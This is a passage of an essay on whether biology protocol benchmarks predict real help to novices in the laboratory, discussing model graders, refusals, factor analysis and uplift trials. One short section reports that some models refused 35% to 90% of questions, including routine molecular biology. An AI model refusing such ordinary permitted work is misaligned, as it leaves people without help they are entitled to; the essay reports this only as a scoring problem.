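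Switching the grader from GPT-5.6 Terra to Claude Opus 5 raised Claude Opus 5's own score the most, by 10.6 points. Claude Opus 5 may favour its own style, or it may credit good points that GPT-5.6 Terra missed. GPT-5.6 Terra shows little sign of favouring itself, since its score rose by 4.8 points, only slightly less than average. The five highest-scoring models kept the same order under both graders. BenchBench-Protocol's rankings are therefore more reliable than its percentages. The best model's 59% of the credit, for example, depends partly on which model graded the answers.

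Agreement between two models also differs from agreement with scientists. Both graders could accept a plausible suggestion that does not work. For example, an answer might correctly identify the detergent as the problem and recommend removing it by dialysis, in which small molecules leak out of a sample through a membrane. Dialysis is standard for removing salts, but Triton X-100 molecules form clusters too large to pass through an ordinary membrane. The student would wait overnight and still have most of the detergent. If the rubric requires only that the answer "suggests removing the detergent or using a test that tolerates it", the answer earns full marks. The graders in BenchBench-Protocol could not search the web, so they could catch this error only from their training or from a warning in the rubric.

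The scale has no negative grades either. An answer that recommends a suitable protein test but also wrongly recommends dialysis would keep its credit for the test, unless a criterion covers the dialysis advice. Longer answers also have more chances to match a criterion. ProtocolQA2 avoids much of this by asking for a single error.

Rubrics can include known mistakes as well as required content, as they do in SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, a set of free-text questions about advanced research problems. When Reflection AI ran the test, three models graded each answer against the rubric, and the majority decided whether it was correct. If each grader were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But models that have learned from the same literature may well share a mistaken belief, for example about dialysis, and in that case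 the majority is little more reliable than a single grader. All three graders were also among the models being tested. A better check would be to have scientists grade a random sample of answers without seeing the models' grades.

### Refusals, formatting and repeated attempts

Some models lose marks for formatting, whether or not their biology is right. The prompt for Reflection AI's multiple-response tests used a dollar sign to mark where the chosen letters should go. Some models copied the sign into their answers, so the software treated clear answers as missing until the researchers corrected for it. BenchBench-Protocol gave zero to answers in the wrong format, which made up 12.1% of attempts by GLM 5.2, an open model. If these failures were spread evenly over the tasks, leaving them out would raise the model's score from 36.9% to about 42% and move it from eighth place to fifth.

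Refusals can have a greater effect on scores. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests, one of which covers routine molecular biology. If refusals are counted as wrong, the score reflects willingness to answer as well as knowledge. Leaving them out is also a problem, because each model is then scored on a slightly different set of questions.

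A benchmark can also report a model's average score across attempts or its best one. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged slightly higher than Kimi K3 on BenchBench-Protocol, at 47.1% to 45.7%. When Sivakumar and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, Kimi K3 led by 62.8% to 57.5%, because its answers varied more. The best-of-ten score is relevant to a scientist who can recognise the best of ten plans, but a beginner who can't tell which of ten Bradford test plans is best is more likely to end up with one of about average quality.

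### Hiding part of the question

Researchers can check for shortcuts by removing information that a model should need. For a single-choice question, they could show the options without the experiment. If a model still picked "detergent in the extracts" far more often than one time in five, something in the options must reveal the answer. Perhaps the correct option is usually the most specific, or the wrong ones describe things that rarely happen. For a VCT question with a photograph, they could remove the photograph and see whether the score falls.

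Protocol benchmark developers do not appear to have published tests that run the same questions with and without their images, though such tests would take little effort. Reflection AI used only the 107 text-only questions in the current version of the VCT and left out the 172 that require images. The best model scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts on the same questions. That result does not show how much the images matter in the other 172 questions, which would have to be run both ways to find out.

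A high score with the experiment hidden would show that a shortcut exists, but not that the model uses it when it can read the whole question. That score would still be a better baseline than the rate expected from blind guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% on five-option questions and 45% when it sees only the options. The standard correction for guessing uses a baseline of 20% and gives an estimate that the model knows 75% of the answers. With a baseline of 45%, the same formula gives 64%.

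## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench both test whether a model can find what is wrong with a written procedure. If they measure the same ability, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on the other. The scores can differ even when the rankings agree, because one test may be harder.

Even good tests of the same ability don't agree perfectly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between models' estimated abilities on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two protocol tests that correlated at about 0.8 would therefore agree about as well as those two editions.

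### An argument over two sets of scores

In 2024, Ivanov, who wrote BioLP-bench, complained in an online discussion that its results and ProtocolQA's were highly inconsistent. He said that nobody knew why, and that the tests might not measure what people thought they did. Righetti, whose blog post on OpenAI's safety tests had started the discussion, thought the scores suggested only that BioLP-bench was about twice as hard. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, and human experts had scored 79% and 38%.

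Ivanov agreed that those figures were consistent and gave his example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had nearly the same scores on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%) but scored 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench.

Guessing could explain some of this, since ProtocolQA is multiple choice and BioLP-bench requires free-text answers. The table applies the usual correction for guessing to the ProtocolQA scores, taking chance as 20%. The last column divides the BioLP-bench score by the corrected ProtocolQA score.

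| Test-taker | ProtocolQA | ProtocolQA, corrected | BioLP-bench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 35% | 7.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 41% | 17% | 0.41 |
| o1-preview | 81% | 76% | 36% | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 79% | 74% | 38% | 0.52 |

After the correction, all four rows except Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fit Righetti's explanation fairly well. With GPT-4o's ratio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 14% on BioLP-bench, twice its actual score. The correction does little to reconcile the benchmarks' results for the two models in Ivanov's example. GPT-4o's ProtocolQA score goes from 1.10 to 1.18 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its BioLP-bench score is 2.4 times as high.

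Chance could account for much of the rest. On a test of about a hundred questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. If chance lowered GPT-4o's score by five points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by five, their true scores would be 58% and 43%, and the corrected ratio would be 1.65. An error of that size is plausible, since GPT-4o scored 57% in OpenAI's own run.

Three models are also too few to show that the tests agree. Both tests rank o1-preview first, GPT-4o second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third, but two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six.

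The human scores are less helpful than they look. Ivanov pointed out that he tested graduate students because his budget was limited, while LAB-Bench tested scientists with PhDs. Righetti had said he would be more troubled if o1-preview matched experts on one test but not on the other. If scientists with PhDs had taken BioLP-bench and scored 50%, the results would have shown this pattern.

### The same puzzle in later models

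xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains another mismatch. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, the ProtocolQA score rose from 76% to 79%, while the BioLP-bench score fell from 47% to 37%. The rise amounts to about three questions and may be chance. The ten-point fall is harder to dismiss, but xAI gives neither a margin of error nor an explanation.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) leaves out BioLP-bench. It reports that Grok 4.20 scored 66% on questions about scientific figures, up from 29% for Grok 4, which xAI attributes to training on images. Scores on planning DNA cloning rose from 45% to 67%. ProtocolQA barely moved, from 76% to 79%, and neither did the VCT, from 55% to 54%. This is weak discriminant evidence, because it shows that other biology scores can rise a lot while protocol scores stay put. But ProtocolQA may simply have had less room to rise.

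Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives four open models' results on several tests. Three of these come from SecureBio: the VCT, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and a test about human pathogens. All three rank gpt-oss-120b first, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). CWM comes second on BioLP-bench, whose rank correlation with each SecureBio test is only 0.4. Meta's own multiple-choice test on protocols, which includes questions about missing steps, ranks Qwen3-Coder first, whereas BioLP-bench ranks it last. The rank correlation between these two protocol tests is −0.4.

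Most of these differences are within the margins of error. On Meta's protocol test, for example, Qwen3-Coder leads gpt-oss-120b by 51.0% to 50.3%, with margins of nearly five points. The perfect agreement among SecureBio's tests may also come partly from their shared question writers and multiple-response format. One difference looks real. CWM beat Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-bench by 17.7% to 12.5%, and their intervals don't overlap. Meta built CWM for writing and reasoning about code, and finding the one harmful change in a protocol may be a little like finding a bug in a program. If so, BioLP-bench scores would partly reflect careful reading rather than knowledge of biology. But Qwen3-Coder is also a coding model, so this is only a guess.

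### General ability as a rival explanation

Even close agreement between ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench might reflect only general ability, since models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on most others.

Epoch AI compared how benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. A correlation of 0.8 between two protocol tests would therefore be weak evidence that they measure a shared laboratory skill if both also correlated at 0.7 with a mathematics test.

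*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), however, found that 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks separated into three abilities and that a single factor fitted poorly. The same kind of analysis could therefore reveal a distinct protocol ability, if models have one.

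### The latent-factor model

Kearns explains the simplest version of this analysis, the latent-factor model:

x = Lf + e

For each AI model, x is the list of its benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, called factors. L is a table of loadings, estimated from many models' scores, that show how strongly each score depends on each ability. The last term, e, covers random error and anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as a confusing answer format.

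Suppose that there are two unrelated abilities, general ability and protocol ability, with these made-up loadings:

| Benchmark | General ability | Protocol ability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| BioLP-bench | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, a general science test | 0.9 | 0 |

If all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings. For ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, that is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.76. For ProtocolQA and GPQA, it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. These correlations are almost equal, so the protocol ability is easy to miss from them alone. Without that ability, the two protocol tests would correlate at 0.56, and the difference between 0.56 and 0.76 is how the factor model detects it.

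In this framework, there is convergent evidence if both protocol tests load on the same factor, and discriminant evidence if GPQA loads on it much less. If all three loaded only on general ability, there would be no statistical reason to treat protocol skill as separate.

Kearns applied the model to 4,395 language models' scores on 19 tasks, which were mostly logic and language puzzles and included none about laboratory protocols. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and adjusting for model size lowered it to 0.48. One factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

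That factor's dominance depended partly on how Kearns expressed the scores. After a conversion that subtracts the chance score and stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37% of the shared variation. Kearns's preferred analysis also lets a model's size influence its abilities, but this hardly changed the split. A study of protocol benchmarks would need a similar conversion because it would combine multiple-choice and free-text scores. Otherwise, differences in answer format could look like differences in ability.

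No published factor analysis appears to include the main protocol benchmarks, although some of the data exist. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA and the text-only VCT questions. The summary reports how scores rose over time, but when nearly all scores are rising, a shared rise is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure a shared ability. A sample of 27 models would also be too small by the standard used in the analysis of 156 models, which requires more than 100. SecureBio now publishes scores for nine companies' models on more than a dozen measures, which could provide a larger sample.

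Such a study would also have to leave out questions that nearly every model now gets right, because they no longer help to rank models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks had become uninformative in this way, and that recent progress showed up mostly on the difficult tasks.

### Strengths and weaknesses within one benchmark

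BenchBench-Protocol reports scores for nine areas of laboratory work, which gives a different way to look for specific skills. A cell biologist who has never purified a protein should do better on cell culture than on protein work. If models had similar specialities, their rankings would change from one area to the next.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that models "differ in overall level rather than in profile". Claude Opus 5 came first in all nine areas. For the six areas with at least 14 tasks, the average pairwise rank correlation, calculated from their reported scores, is about 0.86. Without Claude Opus 5, the average is still about 0.80. The lowest of the 15 correlations, between cell culture and genomics, is 0.70.

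The models may have different specialities. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K3 by 50.8% to 43.0% on staining and imaging, but lost to it by 47.0% to 43.8% on genomics. These areas have only 24 and 19 tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap in both. The benchmark could easily miss moderate specialities, and its results for areas with only one or two tasks are almost uninformative.

The areas also share a grader and an answer format, which would make their rankings more alike.

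The flat profiles could mean that models have a broad protocol skill that applies equally to proteins and cells, or that they are using general reasoning and reading ability. BenchBench-Protocol cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all of its tasks are about protocols. Either way, models don't seem to have the uneven knowledge that people get from years of working in one kind of laboratory.

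### The missing test

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether protocol scores predict anything about laboratory help once general science scores are known. Using results from a trial in which students fix a failing PCR with help from randomly assigned models, they could fit an equation such as:

Success = a + b₁G + b₂P + error

G is the model's general science score and P is its protocol score. If b₂ is clearly above zero, then among models that are equally good at general science, those with higher protocol scores give more useful help. If b₂ is close to zero, a general science test would have predicted success about as well without the protocol test.

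G, the measure of general ability, should combine several tests. A single science test measures general ability imperfectly, so protocol scores could appear to add information only because they measure general ability a second time.

A similar question has come up about economic benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study of whether tests built around particular occupations predict scores on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, better than general tests do. Across ten models, the occupational tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as the general tests in most comparisons. This doesn't establish that they add predictive information beyond what the general tests provide, and GDPval is itself a benchmark, not a real-world outcome.

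The main difficulty is that G and P will probably rise together. If their correlation is 0.9, researchers need about five times as many models to estimate b₂ as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. Each extra model requires its own group of students, so the study quickly becomes expensive.

It would be cheaper to create the difference on purpose. Researchers could give a copy of a model extra training on harmless protocols, then check that both versions still score the same on general science. If students did better with the copy than with the original, the extra protocol knowledge would be the likely reason. If the copy scored much higher on ProtocolQA but students did no better with it, the higher score would have no practical value for that task.

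If b₂ were near zero, protocol scores could still predict success through general ability, since a model that is good at most things may well be a good laboratory adviser. They would be less reliable for unusual models. For example, training a model heavily on protocol questions could raise its protocol scores without making it more helpful.

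## Whether a correct answer can be acted on

Suppose a student is growing an ordinary line of cells, and mycoplasma gets into the flask. Mycoplasmas are tiny bacteria that live among the cells and compete with them for nutrients. If a model is to rescue her project, six premises have to hold:

1. She notices that something is wrong.
2. She describes the problem adequately.
3. The model answers her as well as it would answer a tidy benchmark item.
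4. She recognises a good answer.
5. She can carry it out.
6. The remedy works.

A tidy item might describe a student whose cells have taken an extra day to fill the flask for the past month. The medium is clear, the cells look normal, and a new bottle of serum made no difference. The model has to say what she should check. If it answers "test for mycoplasma", it earns the mark, but it was helped a lot by whoever noticed the slow growth, ruled out the serum and mentioned that the medium was clear.

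### One contaminated flask

Mycoplasma is harder to notice than most bacteria. Most bacteria make the medium cloudy and often turn it yellow, because many media contain a dye that changes colour as the liquid becomes acidic. Mycoplasma doesn't cloud the medium and may barely slow the cells' growth, according to *A Beginner's Guide to Cell Culture* (Weiskirchen, Schröder and colleagues, 2023). *Detection of mycoplasma in contaminated mammalian cell culture using FTIR microspectroscopy* reports that researchers could not tell deliberately infected cells from clean ones under an ordinary microscope. *Development and Evaluation of a New qPCR Assay* cites an estimate that 5–35% of current cell cultures contain mycoplasma. People who don't know their cultures are contaminated will not ask a model about it, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

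If the student does notice, she might write, "My cells are growing slowly. Is it the serum?" She doesn't mention that she has already replaced the serum, or that a flask from another laboratory was put in her incubator last month. Her question also steers the model towards the wrong cause.

The user may supply the missing facts later, but models can handle that badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations in which task details emerged over several messages. Across six kinds of task, models scored 39% lower on average than when they received everything at once. A model that went wrong tended not to recover. In the student's case, it might name the serum as the cause in its first reply and keep returning to it after she says she has changed the bottle.

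Newer systems still have this problem, though not all of them do. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer. Most became less accurate when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy. With some search methods, combining the conversation into a single question restored all the lost accuracy. The student could try the same thing by asking the model to restate all the facts and then answer from scratch.

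Suppose the model now lists four possible causes: poor serum, too few cells at the start, a faulty incubator and mycoplasma. Penicillin doesn't kill mycoplasmas, because it works by stopping bacteria from building cell walls and mycoplasmas don't have cell walls. If the student doesn't know this, she may rule out mycoplasma because her medium contains penicillin. To choose well from the list, she needs some of the knowledge she went to the model for.

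Studies of medical advice suggest that laypeople find it difficult to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly above others, while the laypeople rated them all favourably, though both groups were small. Expertise doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who did not know that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on bad advice.

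If the student accepts the suggestion, she has to test the culture. Weiskirchen and colleagues describe commercial PCR kits that can detect more than 70 species of mycoplasma. She would run her sample beside a positive and a negative control. If she splashes a trace of the positive control into the negative one, she will learn nothing about her cells. A model's answer can include a warning about this, but she still has to keep the samples from mixing.

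If the test is positive, she can throw the flask away and thaw a fresh vial of cells, which works only if someone froze that vial before the contamination began. She can also treat the culture with one of the newer drugs against mycoplasma. Weiskirchen and colleagues report that these drugs usually succeed in a single round, so some students will follow correct advice correctly and still have contaminated cells.

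### What happens when the links multiply

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Replacing the model with one that always answers correctly raises that chance only to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The benchmark score would rise from 80% to 100%, but the student's chance of success would rise by only about seven percentage points.

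Repeated attempts help much more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.26, three attempts give her a chance of about 0.6, and five give her nearly 0.8.

In practice, the links are not independent, because the same person in the same laboratory has to manage most of them. Suppose that half of all students are careful and work in well-run laboratories, and that each link holds with probability 0.95 for them and 0.65 for the rest. The first group succeeds on about 74% of attempts and the second on about 8%. The average chance of success on one attempt is therefore about 41%, compared with 26% if the links were independent, even though the average probability for each link is still 0.8.

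The same differences make repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts. With p at 0.41, it predicts that 93% of students will succeed within five attempts. The true figure in this example is 66%, because nearly all of the well-placed students succeed but only about a third of the others do. Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. If the mycoplasma is in a bottle of medium that the student uses every time, it will contaminate each fresh vial of cells.

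A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to work. If the student's vial tested clean but becomes contaminated after two weeks on her shelf, she can tell the model, since the contamination is good reason to suspect a cause in her laboratory. But she has to notice each failure before she can learn from it, and she may have only two vials left. In the eight-week laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, which most students could not afford to do.

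Measuring uplift, the improvement that access to a model causes, requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. Even an accurate figure for the whole chain would not be enough, because the student might have solved the problem without the model by asking a colleague or reading a website.

### Novices answering benchmark questions with a model's help

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison on computer-based tasks in a study published in February 2026. Ten participants came from fields outside science and engineering, such as English and political science. They worked on written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without models. The tasks came from eight sets, including the VCT and LAB-Bench,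 and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. On the VCT, models raised the novices' average score from 0.051 to 0.277, above the expert virologists' 0.22.

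Yet models often did better alone than with a novice. On SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. On the LAB-Bench questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. A novice who had copied a strong model's answers would have done better than the average participant.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of model, since participants could use several and didn't know which was best. But they also had to decide when to believe the models' answers. About 83% tried to check them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. On one VCT question, a participant found that Claude's answer allowed the use of water, while Gemini's included a warning that water could detach the cells. The participant sensibly did outside research, but a cell biologist would have known which answer to believe.

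The novices also couldn't rely on their confidence to decide when to stop checking. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models averaged about 0.45, and those without models were even more overconfident, averaging about 0.35.

Novices working with models scored higher than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects (0.278 versus 0.211). Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is more useful on open-ended tasks. That is plausible, but they collected only 18 tasks' worth of data on this test and stopped early because some participants had found its questions online.

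Novices did no better with models on the long virology task. They scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the method, so the task was mostly interpreting a document, and Zhang and colleagues think this left less for the models to add. They also accidentally omitted a required part from the participants' instructions, which makes the comparison with models working alone unreliable.

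The study is good evidence that people with little biological training can get useful answers from a model and pass them on. The conditions were favourable, because every participant started with a written question and could paste all of it into a chat window. A novice given the mycoplasma item, for example, would not have needed to know that clear medium was worth mentioning.

The study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio provides no evidence about how well participants handle cells, because nobody touched any. Scale AI notes in its summary that people would still have to translate the knowledge into real-world action. A participant could earn full marks by entering "test for mycoplasma" on a form without knowing which box in the freezer was the test kit.

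### Medical advice that got lost on the way

A larger study measured how much information is lost at several stages of getting medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name relevant conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three AI models from 2024, and the rest used their usual methods, mostly internet searches.

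When the models received the full descriptions, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases. The participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Participants without models did better at naming conditions and about equally well at deciding what to do.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, even though the full description was on the screen. A student looking at a flask has no such description to copy. Participants were also poor at picking out the right conditions when the models suggested several. About 34% of the models' suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants listed at the end.

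Scores on multiple-choice medical questions about the same topics did little to predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Protocol benchmarks might predict real use better, but this gap is a reason to check whether they do.

The models in the medical study are old, and users with more background knowledge may lose less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) describes a trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The two studies used different cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. But a biology student who knows what serum does is probably closer to the medical students than to the general public, unlike a complete beginner.

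### When a model helps more than its score suggests

For the reasons above, benchmark scores can look too optimistic, but they could also be too pessimistic, because most protocol items allow the model only one answer. In a conversation, the model can ask the student whether anything new has entered her incubator, explain why penicillin won't help, or suggest that she test a neighbour's flask as well. This improves both the information the model receives and the student's ability to act on its answer, but a single-answer score doesn't measure either improvement.

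A model could even help the student notice the problem. If she asks in her first week how to look after her cells, the model could advise her to test for mycoplasma every month. She would then find the contamination without having to spot a slight change in growth. A troubleshooting item can't measure whether a model would give this advice, because the item begins after the problem has started.

Photographs can replace some of the description. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote troubleshooting questions about problems a beginner would meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Each question combined an image with text in the style of a novice asking for help. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of questions, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models overtook them in mid-2025. Models can therefore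 answer some vague questions from beginners. However, AISI's staff chose the photographs, and a real beginner might send a blurred picture of the wrong part of the flask. A culture contaminated with mycoplasma would probably look normal even in a perfect picture taken through an ordinary microscope.

In its laboratory studies, AISI found that novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. The conversations may have helped them, but people who got further also had more to ask about, and keen participants may have both asked more and worked harder. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, neither the amount of model use nor the number of images uploaded predicted who would succeed at cell culture.

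People may also need time to learn how to use a model well. Righetti, who helped run that trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that such experiments measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and so may underestimate the model. He points out that 40% of participants never uploaded an image. He thinks images may be useful for troubleshooting experiments, but that it will take more data to know.

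A benchmark that uses another model to play the beginner could give a misleading picture of which problems a model can help with. Bean and colleagues tried this approach with their medical cases. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than the real ones, and were far more consistent. The cases in which they succeeded bore no relation to those in which real people did.

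Real beginners are slower and more expensive to test, and their skill at using a model will change. A student who has learned to send a photograph, list what she has already tried and ask how to check the answer will get more from the same model than she did a year earlier, even though its benchmark score is the same.

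## Evidence from work in physical laboratories

Hong and colleagues, most of them from the research group Active Site, tested whether AI models would help novices do molecular biology without a teacher. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting this work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial is the largest of its kind to be published, and the models it tested were among the best of their time on protocol benchmarks.

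Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before being assigned to a group. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some biology questions. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and the VCT. Righetti notes in his post for METR that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

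The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling plasmids, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, choose reagents from a list that included irrelevant ones and work out how to use the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

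### What the novices achieved

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The table shows the results for each task, with rounded percentages calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
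| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling plasmids | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where the difference in success rates had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit, and a two-sided test would roughly double that value. They had registered the one-sided test in advance, so they did not pick it to improve the result. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The gap in success rates was wider among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% with models and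 62.5% without (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable, because people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with models would succeed 1.42 times as often as those without them on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced success or greatly increased it, and the researchers estimated about an 85% chance that they helped.

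Pooling also changes the main result. People with models completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as people without them, but the pooled estimate of this ratio is 1.32 because it also uses results from tasks on which models seemed to help. Pooling is sensible if models help about equally with every task, but misleading if they help people grow cells without helping them assemble plasmids.

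Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models reached each step except the final one of plasmid assembly. These 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few capable people can raise their group's share at every step. The result also depends on the choice of steps. Ten people in each group met the official halfway goal for virus production, which was stricter than the nearest of the 22 steps. Still, one would expect this pattern if models mainly help beginners get started.

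Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also said that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Given the pooled interval, a fivefold uplift is unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

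### How participants used the models

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both they and the internet group named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to open a bottle without contaminating it, while a chatbot's text can only describe these things. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped.

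The finding that heavier users were no more successful at growing cells does not rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use, since the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who are stuck also ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. The interval for uploading images, from 0.59 to 1.52, is wide too, so the 40% who never uploaded one may have missed some help.

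The models' failures were clearest in plasmid assembly. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

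Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that, of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 were using the wrong pieces of DNA by their last attempt and another four were using the wrong joining method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original data had suggested that poor handling was the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 had asked for the correct materials and only 12 had succeeded. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

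Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however good their manual skills. Some of them might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. SecureBio, which also writes the VCT, has some interest in an explanation other than a gap between benchmark and laboratory performance. However, the counts come from what participants wrote in their notebooks during the trial.

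Unlike a failure of handling, this failure involved a skill that a written test can measure, because choosing pieces of DNA is done on a computer. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on questions about DNA cloning, the technique used to assemble plasmids. Those questions may have been easier than the real task, or the models may have been able to do the task when an expert described it but not when a novice did. Rodriguez and colleagues offer some support for the second explanation, as they found that mid-2025 models coped much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do.

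*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) presents a newer test of cloning plans but acknowledges that the test does not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench. The test gives the model one fixed request from a scientist, with no chance to ask what materials are available.

### Rival explanations for the gap

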